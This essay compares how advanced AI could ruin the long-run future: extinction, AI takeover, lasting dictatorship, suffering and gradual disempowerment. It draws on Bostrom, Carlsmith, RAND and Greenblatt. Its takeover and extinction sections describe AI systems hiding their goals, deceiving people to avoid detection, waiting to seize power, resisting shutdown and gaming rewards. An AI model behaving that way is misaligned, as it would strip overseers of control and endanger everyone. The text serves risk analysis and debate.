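# How the long-run future could go badly with advanced AI: extinction, loss of control, astronomical suffering, emulation economies and stagnation compared

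## What it means for the long-run future to go badly

The long-run future is the period over which intelligent life from Earth could survive, which might be thousands of years or many billions. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have described several ways in which advanced artificial intelligence could make it go badly. AI systems might kill everyone. People might live on with no say over what happens to them, ruled by machines or by a dictator whom machines keep in power. Enormous numbers of minds might suffer. Software copies of human brains might work in a crowded economy that pays them barely enough to keep running. Or progress might stop for good, at a level not far above today's. Much of the literature calls all of these existential catastrophes, though some fit the term better than others.

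### Existential catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct prematurely, or that something will permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. This standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

That definition includes the word "premature" because only an early end is relevant to deciding how to act. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does. The definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "the human species" because a change of species need not be a loss. Our descendants might evolve, or alter themselves, until biologists would no longer class them as *Homo sapiens*, and they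 might be better off for it. Bostrom even suggests that permanently preventing that kind of change could itself be an existential catastrophe.

The second half of the definition, about lost potential, needs more argument. Bostrom quotes a 1984 thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he believed most people would say the opposite. With eight billion people alive, the 100% war would kill only about 80 million more people than the 99% war. But it would also prevent all later generations from existing, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years.

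This works only if the survivors of the 99% war recover. If they never do, nearly everything that made the 100% war so terrible has still happened, although humanity has not gone extinct. Greaves describes a case of this sort, in which a small remnant of humanity lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. Greaves also gives the examples of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people. A definition limited to extinction would miss all of these cases.

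Greaves prefers to read humanity's "potential" as expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Another reading is that potential means the best future still possible. To test that reading, Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but that has about a 1% chance of falling. Because a good future remains possible, this reading implies that the dictatorship has destroyed none of humanity's potential, which cannot be right. On the expected-value reading, a takeover that moves most of the probability from very good futures to very bad ones does count as destroying potential, even if humanity might still recover.

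### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom classifies existential catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, which a civilisation reaches when its capabilities allow economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build sentient software. It counts as mature even if it has done none of these things, as long as it could do them quickly and easily once it decided to.

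- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, as it would in Parfit's 100% war.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A stable world regime might block all further technological change, for example, or civilisation might collapse and not recover.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity but, irreversibly, obtains only a small part of the value it could have had. In one of Bostrom's examples machines replace biological minds and lack conscious experience, which leaves a very rich civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.
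- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and something destroys them later, such as an encounter with hostile extraterrestrials.

Bostrom says little about subsequent ruination because people alive now can hardly influence what happens after technological maturity, except by helping humanity reach it in good condition.

We can identify extinction or stagnation without making moral judgments, by checking whether anyone is left and what their technology can do. To identify flawed realization or subsequent ruination, we also have to judge how much value a future contains and how much it could have contained. Some of these judgments are easy, since few people would defend a future in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. But Bostrom also mentions a world with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks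 some other crucial ingredient of a good future. It is much less obvious how to judge that case, or who gets to decide what the ingredient is.

People also disagree on moral grounds about whether extinction would be bad, though whether it has happened is a matter of fact. Greaves lists several grounds for doubt: some theories give little or no weight to people who would otherwise never exist, some give relieving suffering much higher priority than creating happiness, and some critics think the harm humans do to other animals outweighs the value of human lives. Greaves expects that even these doubters would probably count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

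The philosopher Toby Ord uses a coarser division in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020): extinction; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave people permanently reduced to foraging as an example of collapse, and "a world in chains" under global totalitarian rule as an example of dystopia.

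### Lock-in, singletons and digital minds

Every tyranny so far has ended or could still end. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and neighbours invade. Anyone who thinks a bad state of the world could last for millions of years needs to explain why these things would stop happening. A few concepts recur in the existing explanations.

Lock-in occurs when the world enters a state, such as a particular regime or set of values, and does not leave it for a very long time, if ever. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes one way this could happen. A dominant power trains an AI system to uphold a constitution and gives it the means to enforce it. The power stores copies of the system in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions have not drifted.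 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the same transition, points out that a leader with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies needs far fewer human supporters, and so has fewer people to fear. Lock-in can also happen when change is possible, because the people in power may never want to change course.

"Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body at the highest level, able to settle all major coordination problems in the world. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) allows that a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be one. A singleton might do a great deal of good, for instance by preventing arms races. But if it went wrong, it would lack the outside checks on an ordinary state, which rivals can overtake, its people can leave, and better-run places can inspire to reform.

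A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. If it is also conscious, it is a digital mind. Software does not age and is easy to copy, so emulation could help a ruler lock in power. Forethought asks the reader to imagine that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

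### How many lives are at stake

Copying also explains why some estimates of how many lives the future could hold are so large. Bostrom's smallest estimate leaves out software minds and space travel. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at any one time, that gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of roughly a century each.

The largest of Bostrom's worked estimates assumes that future minds run mainly on computers. It also assumes that a star can power 10^42 computer operations a second and that a human brain performs 10^17. One star could then power 10^25 emulated brains at once, and stars last about five billion years on average. Bostrom's other assumptions imply something like 10^19 usable stars. Multiplying the number of brains per star, the years and the number of stars gives roughly 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives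 of ordinary length.

The immediate damage from a disaster is tiny compared with such totals. The two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population over the last century, but humanity would not recover from an existential catastrophe. Even using the figure of 10^16 lives, lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Bostrom therefore proposes, as a rule of thumb, that altruists should above all maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

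How much should anyone trust this arithmetic? The figure of 10^52 depends on hardware that nobody has built and on emulations having experiences at all. Bostrom's reply is that even a 1% chance of its being correct leaves the stakes enormous. The moral assumptions seem to me, so to speak, the softer part:

 the sum treats the value of lives as something that simply adds up, and gives a person who might exist in a billion years the same weight as one alive today. Many philosophers reject one or both of those ideas.

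Another objection is empirical, that extinction might not leave this part of the universe empty. Forethought estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and guesses that there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle the region if nothing from Earth did. If such replacements would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth perhaps three quarters less than the simple sum implies. These are guesses from one essay, and a quarter of 10^16 is still a vast number, but they narrow the gap between extinction and bad futures with survivors.

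### What AI can do in late 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). AI also does a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and the company wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. Its agents' performance is uneven. They finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference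 (running trained models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Models are also weak at judgment. When the evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The outcomes, and where they overlap

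AI could cause extinction in more than one way, including through an AI takeover, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. A takeover could also leave people alive but permanently disempowered, meaning that they lose the ability to steer their future. A human dictator with loyal machines could also permanently disempower everyone else. An s-risk is a risk of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. In an emulation economy, ems (emulated human minds) do most of the work, and whether this would be bad is disputed. Permanent stagnation is used here as Bostrom defined it.

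These categories overlap. Forethought thinks an AI takeover would probably be followed by an advanced AI civilisation. If the AI systems killed every human and then built one, that would be human extinction in the everyday sense. It may not be extinction by Bostrom's definitions, because he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include the machines. The outcome would then count as a flawed realization, or as no existential catastrophe if the machines' civilisation were good enough.

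Astronomical suffering fits the scheme worst. Bostrom notes that some conditions may be much worse than death, but sets them aside. Greaves describes an admittedly unrealistic case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. A definition that requires permanent loss excludes this case because the suffering does not change the later future.

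Dictatorship can fall under several headings at once. Bostrom observes that a repressive world regime could produce either stagnation or a flawed realization. If the regime also banned new technology permanently, a forecaster could count the same future as both disempowerment and stagnation, and adding the two probabilities would overstate the danger.

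## Human extinction caused by AI

Human extinction, in the everyday sense, means that every human dies, whether or not machines carry on afterwards. AI could cause it only if an AI system, or people using one, had the means to kill everyone, including people in very remote places. Even with the means, a system that had taken over the world might leave people alone, keep a few of them, or wipe them out without aiming to. Whether AI could kill everyone is therefore a separate question from whether it would, and the evidence on the two is quite different.

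### Could AI kill everyone?

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the RAND Corporation think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that they counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They also set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

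RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI could cause human extinction using nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering. Even if an AI somehow fired all of the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries hold, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread.

The researchers could not say that an AI using pathogens was likely to cause human extinction, but they could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. Some communities would also isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and an AI would have to reach those too.

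Geoengineering here means deliberately overheating the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, even if only near the poles, but the researchers judged that deliberate heating on an industrial scale might not. They called this a true extinction threat, although *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes them as unsure what AI would contribute to it.

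Their overall finding was that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but remains possible. None of the three routes could lead there by accident, in their view, and an AI that set out to follow one would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as factories or weapons;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get help and avoid detection;
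- a way to keep running, and to keep acting, after the people who maintain power stations and data centres have died.

Vermeer adds that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the scholarly literature, similarly concludes that human extinction may seem unlikely but remains possible.

The Existential Risk Observatory thought the RAND team had tested the wrong plan. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), points out that conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. Once an AI had irreversible control, the reply argues, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also doubted that three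 human researchers could guess which technologies a much more intelligent AI would choose.

A reader of that reply defended RAND, arguing that control over the world does not make nuclear weapons any better at reaching everybody, and that the researchers had deliberately limited themselves to particular techniques. That is fair, but it means they answered a narrower question than their title suggests. In today's world an AI would have to meet all four requirements at once, in secret and against opposition. An AI already in lasting control would not need to hide or persuade anyone, and it could wait until robots ran the power stations.

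Even the aim of causing extinction may be unnecessary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that AI could contribute to extinction without hostility or any explicit intention to harm, through organisational failures and competitive pressure as well as misaligned systems. RAND's claim that extinction requires intent holds for the three technologies it studied, but not obviously for an AI that fills the planet with factories and ignores what people there need.

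### Could AI take over?

Much therefore depends on whether AI could gain lasting control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes the best-known case that it could. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking or persuasion, that make plans and carry them out, and that understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

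| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
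| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

"Aligned" here means only that a system will not seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters. Carlsmith called the resulting 5% estimate unstable and found that optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Critics have attacked every premise. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions some who doubt that anyone could build machines this powerful by 2070. That doubt is harder to defend now that AI can do some research tasks that take a skilled person days. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing a loss of control, and they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding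 what they do and resisting shutdown. But 2070 is 44 years away, and the 65% estimate now looks low.

Carlsmith's main doubt about whether people would want to build systems that plan for themselves was that collections of specialised tools might do most of the work just as well. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) expects customers to prefer AI that takes a broad objective and works out how to achieve it. A car owner, similarly, tells the mechanic about an odd noise and does not specify the repair, because working out the repair is most of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell coding agents of this kind, and private investment in AI worldwide grew from about $5 billion in 2013 to $150 billion in 2024. If we treat both of these premises as certain and keep Carlsmith's other four figures unchanged, the total rises from 5% to about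 10%.

### Is alignment hard enough for this to matter?

Most of the serious disagreement is about alignment. Developers have to reward what they can measure, which may not be what they want. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Goals can also go wrong when the environment changes. Another agent learned to open chests in a game but also learned to seek keys, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Advanced systems are hard to interpret, so developers may not notice such mistakes, and a system with bad goals may have reason to conceal them.

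Thorstad accepts all of this but denies that it is enough. Almost any system will be slightly misaligned, but a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would worry nobody. The argument requires a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that it would accept disempowering humans to achieve it. Thorstad says that none of the known examples is close to being this misaligned, and that many of them involve very simple agents. Language models understand instructions much better than those agents did. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by now an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

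That is weak evidence, because a system that understood morality perfectly but did not care about it would give the same answer. Thorstad agrees that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it. On the other side, Thompson cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which AI systems pursued or showed interest in gaining power, and in September 2026 Axios reported recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Such cases make it hard to believe that developers catch every problem before release, but they do not show misalignment on the scale that Thorstad asks for.

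Carlsmith's own 40% reflects a similar uncertainty. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But developers need only a system that does not seek power in the circumstances it will actually face, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help considerably with that.

### Would misaligned systems seek power?

The usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Money, computing power and staying switched on would help an AI whether it wanted to cure cancer or make paperclips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains that people often mistakenly think a misaligned AI must be conscious to be dangerous, when AI can behave strategically either way.

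Thorstad replies that the argument conflates three claims. The first, that power would help with many goals, is plainly true. The second, that agents with those goals will therefore pursue power, is less clear, because agents usually have other goals too. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. A takeover requires the third and strongest claim, that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to settle the matter mathematically. In their model, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open, and shutdown closes options. Thorstad thinks this result also fails to establish the third claim.

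People have offered two arguments to close the gap. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 study of opinions about AI risk, found that pessimists often reason that most possible goals have no place for humans, so a capable AI with the wrong goals will push humans aside. But developers train systems on human writing and select the ones that behave well, so the share of possible goals that would be fatal is weak evidence of how likely an AI is to have one. The second argument, which seems stronger, is about competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that systems that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. If so, it may not matter that most AI systems have scruples, as long as a few lack them.

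### Could humans stop them?

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far less harm than the disempowerment of everyone. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that people would stop a failure of that size before it disempowered everyone. Smaller failures would come first and frighten governments into acting. Humans have held back from tempting technologies before. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and nobody clones people commercially. A rogue system would also face defenders with capable AI of their own.

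This reassurance depends on having time to react. If AI increasingly does the work of improving AI, as it has begun to, a very large failure might follow soon after a small one. Caution also costs money, and companies that skip it gain an advantage. Some systems might behave well for years after deployment and try to seize power only when they have a good chance of succeeding. A takeover also doesn't require a single AI that rules the world. Carlsmith notes that humans as a whole decide what happens to chimpanzees, even though no one human rules them.

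Critics dispute Carlsmith's final premise, that all this would be a catastrophe. Some hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the right values and act on them. Carlsmith doubts this, because a machine programmed to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets more intelligent. Others object on moral grounds, for instance because they think AI successors could be wiser than us.

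Critics also object to the method, because multiplying six probabilities, each below 100%, tends to give a small answer. In a review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?", Eli argues that the paper's structure biases readers towards low estimates, because it focuses on how a catastrophe might happen rather than on how the world might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly worries that Carlsmith follows only one of many routes to disaster. Carlsmith agrees that the figure is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. But he also felt that such specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and he noticed that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

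### Would an AI that didn't care about people kill them?

Carlsmith's figures concern the loss of power, and people can lose power without dying. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares explains why he expects an AI that is completely indifferent to humans to kill them anyway. He argues that it would have reason to take both the energy in living things and the energy of the sun, and that the Earth would freeze without the sun's energy. People who have just built one superintelligence might also build another, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports much the same forecast from others who expect superintelligence to escape human control and, at some point, divert the resources that people live on.

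Thompson disagrees, even about an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. People produce things, and a ruler who takes everything today gets less tomorrow. Suppose that an AI gets S by seizing everything people have now, and s in each later period, when they no longer have much reason to work. If it taxes them instead, it gets T every period. The letter δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values the next period compared with this one. Taxing is better for the AI when

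δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the AI will tax people as long as δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. By this reasoning, the worst outcome can occur only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor flee to a rival AI. Even a short-lived, opportunistic AI might have to pay in advance for what it wants, because people could otherwise refuse to produce more than they need for themselves.

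The model's weakness is its assumption that people are the only source of what the AI wants, so the AI can trade with them, tax them or rob them, but cannot replace them. If machines could get more out of the same land and energy, a patient AI would have more reason to replace people, because it would have longer to gain back the resources it spent on replacing them. Soares illustrates this with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Those that remain are alive because some people enjoy having them around. So unless humans stay useful indefinitely, their survival depends on whether the AI, or someone it deals with, has some reason to want them alive.

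### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Soares that a wholly indifferent AI with all the power would kill everyone, but he thinks total indifference is unlikely. In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he gave numerical estimates of what would follow a takeover, though he called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of the takeover as a result of it. If an AI changes people against their will into something unrecognisable, he counts that as death.

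Greenblatt considers three causes of death. An AI might kill people to take or keep power. It might build industry so fast that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. Or it might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

Industrial expansion accounts for most of the extinction risk in the estimate. Greenblatt's main point is that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. Sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that can spread through space would lose less than a billionth of the resources it will eventually reach. An AI that spared people might still wreck the rest of the Earth while keeping them alive in a shelter.

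So a very weak motive might be enough for an AI to keep humans alive. The AI might care slightly about humans for their own sake, or someone else, such as aliens it expects to meet, might reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, an idea from decision theory in which two parties who can never communicate still reach a kind of bargain, because each can predict what the other would do in return.

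He puts the chance that some such weak motive exists at 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at about 20%. An AI might be so impatient that it would not accept even a month's delay. Several AI systems might be racing each other, so that none could afford to slow down. Or saving humans might be so far down the list that the AI never gets round to it. The chance that a weak motive exists and suffices is therefore

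0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%.

Greenblatt then lowers his estimate of the risk slightly, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than this and because some AI systems may not pursue rapid growth at all. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

An active wish to kill adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. An AI might, for example, come out of training with odd preferences about humans, since humans feature so heavily in its training data. The takeover itself adds another 5 points. If the later expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of all people on average, though the true figure could be almost nobody or the majority. The chance of extinction is then

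15% + 4% + 5% = 24%, which he rounds to 25%.

In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die from all three causes:

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%.

His main result is that if misaligned AI takes over, the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive, with a one-in-four chance that everyone dies. Combining this with Carlsmith's original figures gives roughly a 1.4% chance that AI takes over by 2070 and humanity dies out as a result. With Carlsmith's later estimate of over 10%, the chance would be at least 2.5%.

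Greenblatt later raised his estimates in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35%, and the chance that it causes something like extinction at about 25%. If his other estimates stay the same, the total chance of extinction after a takeover rises to about a third.

He thought there was only about a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He put the chance that trade would provide the incentive at about 75%, assuming that the AI cares about acausal trade at all and nobody offers it more to do something else. Anyone who finds bargains with distant aliens or unreachable civilisations far-fetched would therefore start nearer 35% than 85% and arrive at a much higher chance of extinction.

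### Why others think extinction is nearly certain

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect extinction with near certainty if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They disagree with Greenblatt mainly about the weak motive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it completely, because the AI would have to keep caring as it becomes vastly more capable and reconsiders what it wants.

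In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover nearer 50% than 99%, and said Soares was far too confident about the psychology of machines that do not exist yet. He argued that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Minds produced by a messy training process might well have stray concerns of this kind. Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was war between AI systems, because each might grab whatever it could to win.

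Other critics question whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on keeping them alive. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy, and an AI that mildly likes humans may prefer what else it could do with that galaxy. Greenblatt replies that not every kind of concern works this way, and that even people who want to do as much good as possible would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

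Neither Greenblatt nor Soares can point to an AI that has faced such a choice. Greenblatt's argument requires AIs to have a specific kind of concern for humans, one that leads them to set aside a share of resources however valuable those resources turn out to be. It is hard to see why training would produce that kind of concern 85% of the time. Soares's argument requires that training almost never produce it, and he has not shown that either.

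Another group of critics expects either very few deaths or total extinction, and little in between. They argue that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would be vulnerable to sabotage or to a rival AI built by people, so it might kill everyone early on to be safe. An overwhelmingly powerful AI would face neither threat and could take over with very few deaths. Greenblatt replies that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that killing people would only provoke resistance to an AI that is gradually gaining power. His critics are not persuaded, because coup leaders want a living population to rule and an AI may have no use for one.

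Part of the dispute is about what counts as dying. Soares accepts that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he would count as killing us. He also finds it plausible that an AI would store copies of human brains and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt would not call it death if the people involved were content with the arrangement on reflection.

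Both of them think the exact odds matter less than preventing the takeover, because any survivors would have no say over the future. One commenter on Soares's essay strongly objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that it would therefore be deceptive to tell people that death is nearly certain if it is not.

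## Survival without control: disempowerment and lasting dictatorship

Humanity can survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it permanently loses most of its potential. After an AI takeover, this may be more likely than extinction, since by Greenblatt's estimates some people would usually survive. People could also lose control without an AI takeover. They might gradually hand work and decisions to AI until nothing depended on them, or a few people might use obedient AI to seize power and keep it.

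### When AI takes over and people live

What the survivors kept would depend on why the AI had spared them. At worst they might have only a shelter on a wrecked Earth. An AI that cared a bit more about them could leave them the whole planet, cure their diseases and make them richer than anyone alive today. They could still raise children, practise a religion and hold elections, but they could vote only on matters the AI had left to them. They could not stop it from changing its mind about them or from using the rest of the universe badly. Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees applies here too. Chimpanzees in a well-run reserve may live well, but they have no say in its budget.

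Suppose that people survive but keep only a billionth of the resources within reach. If a future's value is proportional to the resources behind it, and nothing the AI does with the rest has any value, then humanity has lost all but a billionth of its potential, and the outcome is barely better than extinction.

Someone could reject any of these assumptions. To someone who mainly wants the people of Earth to live well, a comfortable reserve preserves most of what matters. And if the AI builds a civilisation that is good in itself, much less is lost, even though people did not choose it. Carlsmith's 95% probability for his final premise, that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is therefore a judgment about values as much as a forecast.

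### Losing control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose all influence over their own civilisation even if AI improved only in small steps and no system ever plotted to gain power. Most stories about AI risk, by contrast, include a moment when the machines turn on people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. These people can strike, emigrate, desert or shop elsewhere, so institutions that want to keep their cooperation have to treat them tolerably. In the authors' view, this dependence has kept societies roughly in line with human interests, and AI could end it.

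In the economy, a company replaces some of its workers with cheaper AI, and its competitors have to follow. Companies then replace managers too, because a firm that waits for a human to approve each decision is slower than one that doesn't. As wages shrink as a share of income, people buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, and more of its output goes to things AI-run firms buy, such as chips and power stations.

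The state then collects most of its revenue from those firms and little from wages. If it also automates its offices, police and army, it no longer has to worry about a tax revolt, a strike or a mutiny. People may still be able to vote, but the government could ignore the result without losing anything it needs.

Culture changes for a related reason. Until now an idea could spread only through human minds, so ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out eventually. Once AI systems write, select and read much of what circulates, an idea can spread because those systems favour it, even if it harms people. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, warned about this in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. AI companions could also weaken people's ties to each other, and so their ability to organise.

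Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. At present, voters can use the state to restrain companies, and a protest movement can change the culture and then the law. But rich AI-run firms would lobby a state that depended on their taxes, in a culture where people had come to see human judgment as second-rate. People would be losing all their means of resistance at about the same time.

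The usual precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil. Such governments need less from their citizens and often concede less to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and several Gulf monarchies share a good deal of their oil money with citizens who have little political power. If AI follows the same pattern, institutions that are strong beforehand might survive. However, even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so it is an incomplete test of what happens when a state doesn't need people at all.

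### Would aligned AI protect people?

The obvious objection is that people would have AI on their side. If everyone had an honest and competent AI adviser that pursued its user's goals, it would warn them when a new law was likely to leave them powerless in twenty years. Ministers and shareholders would also insist on honest reports from the systems under them. If a few organisations went astray while obeying the letter of the law, everyone else could see it and respond through the courts or at the next election. People would therefore have to give their power away knowingly, which few would be foolish enough to do.

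Wiblin argued that if humans own all the AI systems, the profits go to humans, and that it is odd to call people economically disempowered when their income is rising.

Duvenaud replied that even a perfectly aligned AI does not free its owner from competition. Such an AI might honestly tell its owner that it can build a successor that will keep the owner in business, but that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Refusing could mean bankruptcy, so the owner accepts, and faces the same choice again a year later. After seven upgrades at those odds, the chance that the owner still has an aligned AI is 0.9^7, or about 48%.

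Not everyone would have equally good AI advisers. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable systems for themselves, because an AI that could organise an effective protest might also organise a coup. Advisers to the very rich could use strategies that require a lot of capital, leaving the other 99% of people with hardly any influence. Income from shares is not safe either if it depends on a state that no longer needs the shareholders.

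It is not entirely clear which of these replies matters most. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* could not tell whether Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone would get an aligned AI, or think that people would lose control even if everyone did. The second claim is much stronger. Good advisers seem to be a defence against losing power without noticing. They help less when everybody sees the danger but nobody can safely stop first, as in an arms race between states. Yet the same advisers could help negotiate and enforce a treaty, and a government that still obeys its voters can tax or ban what they dislike.

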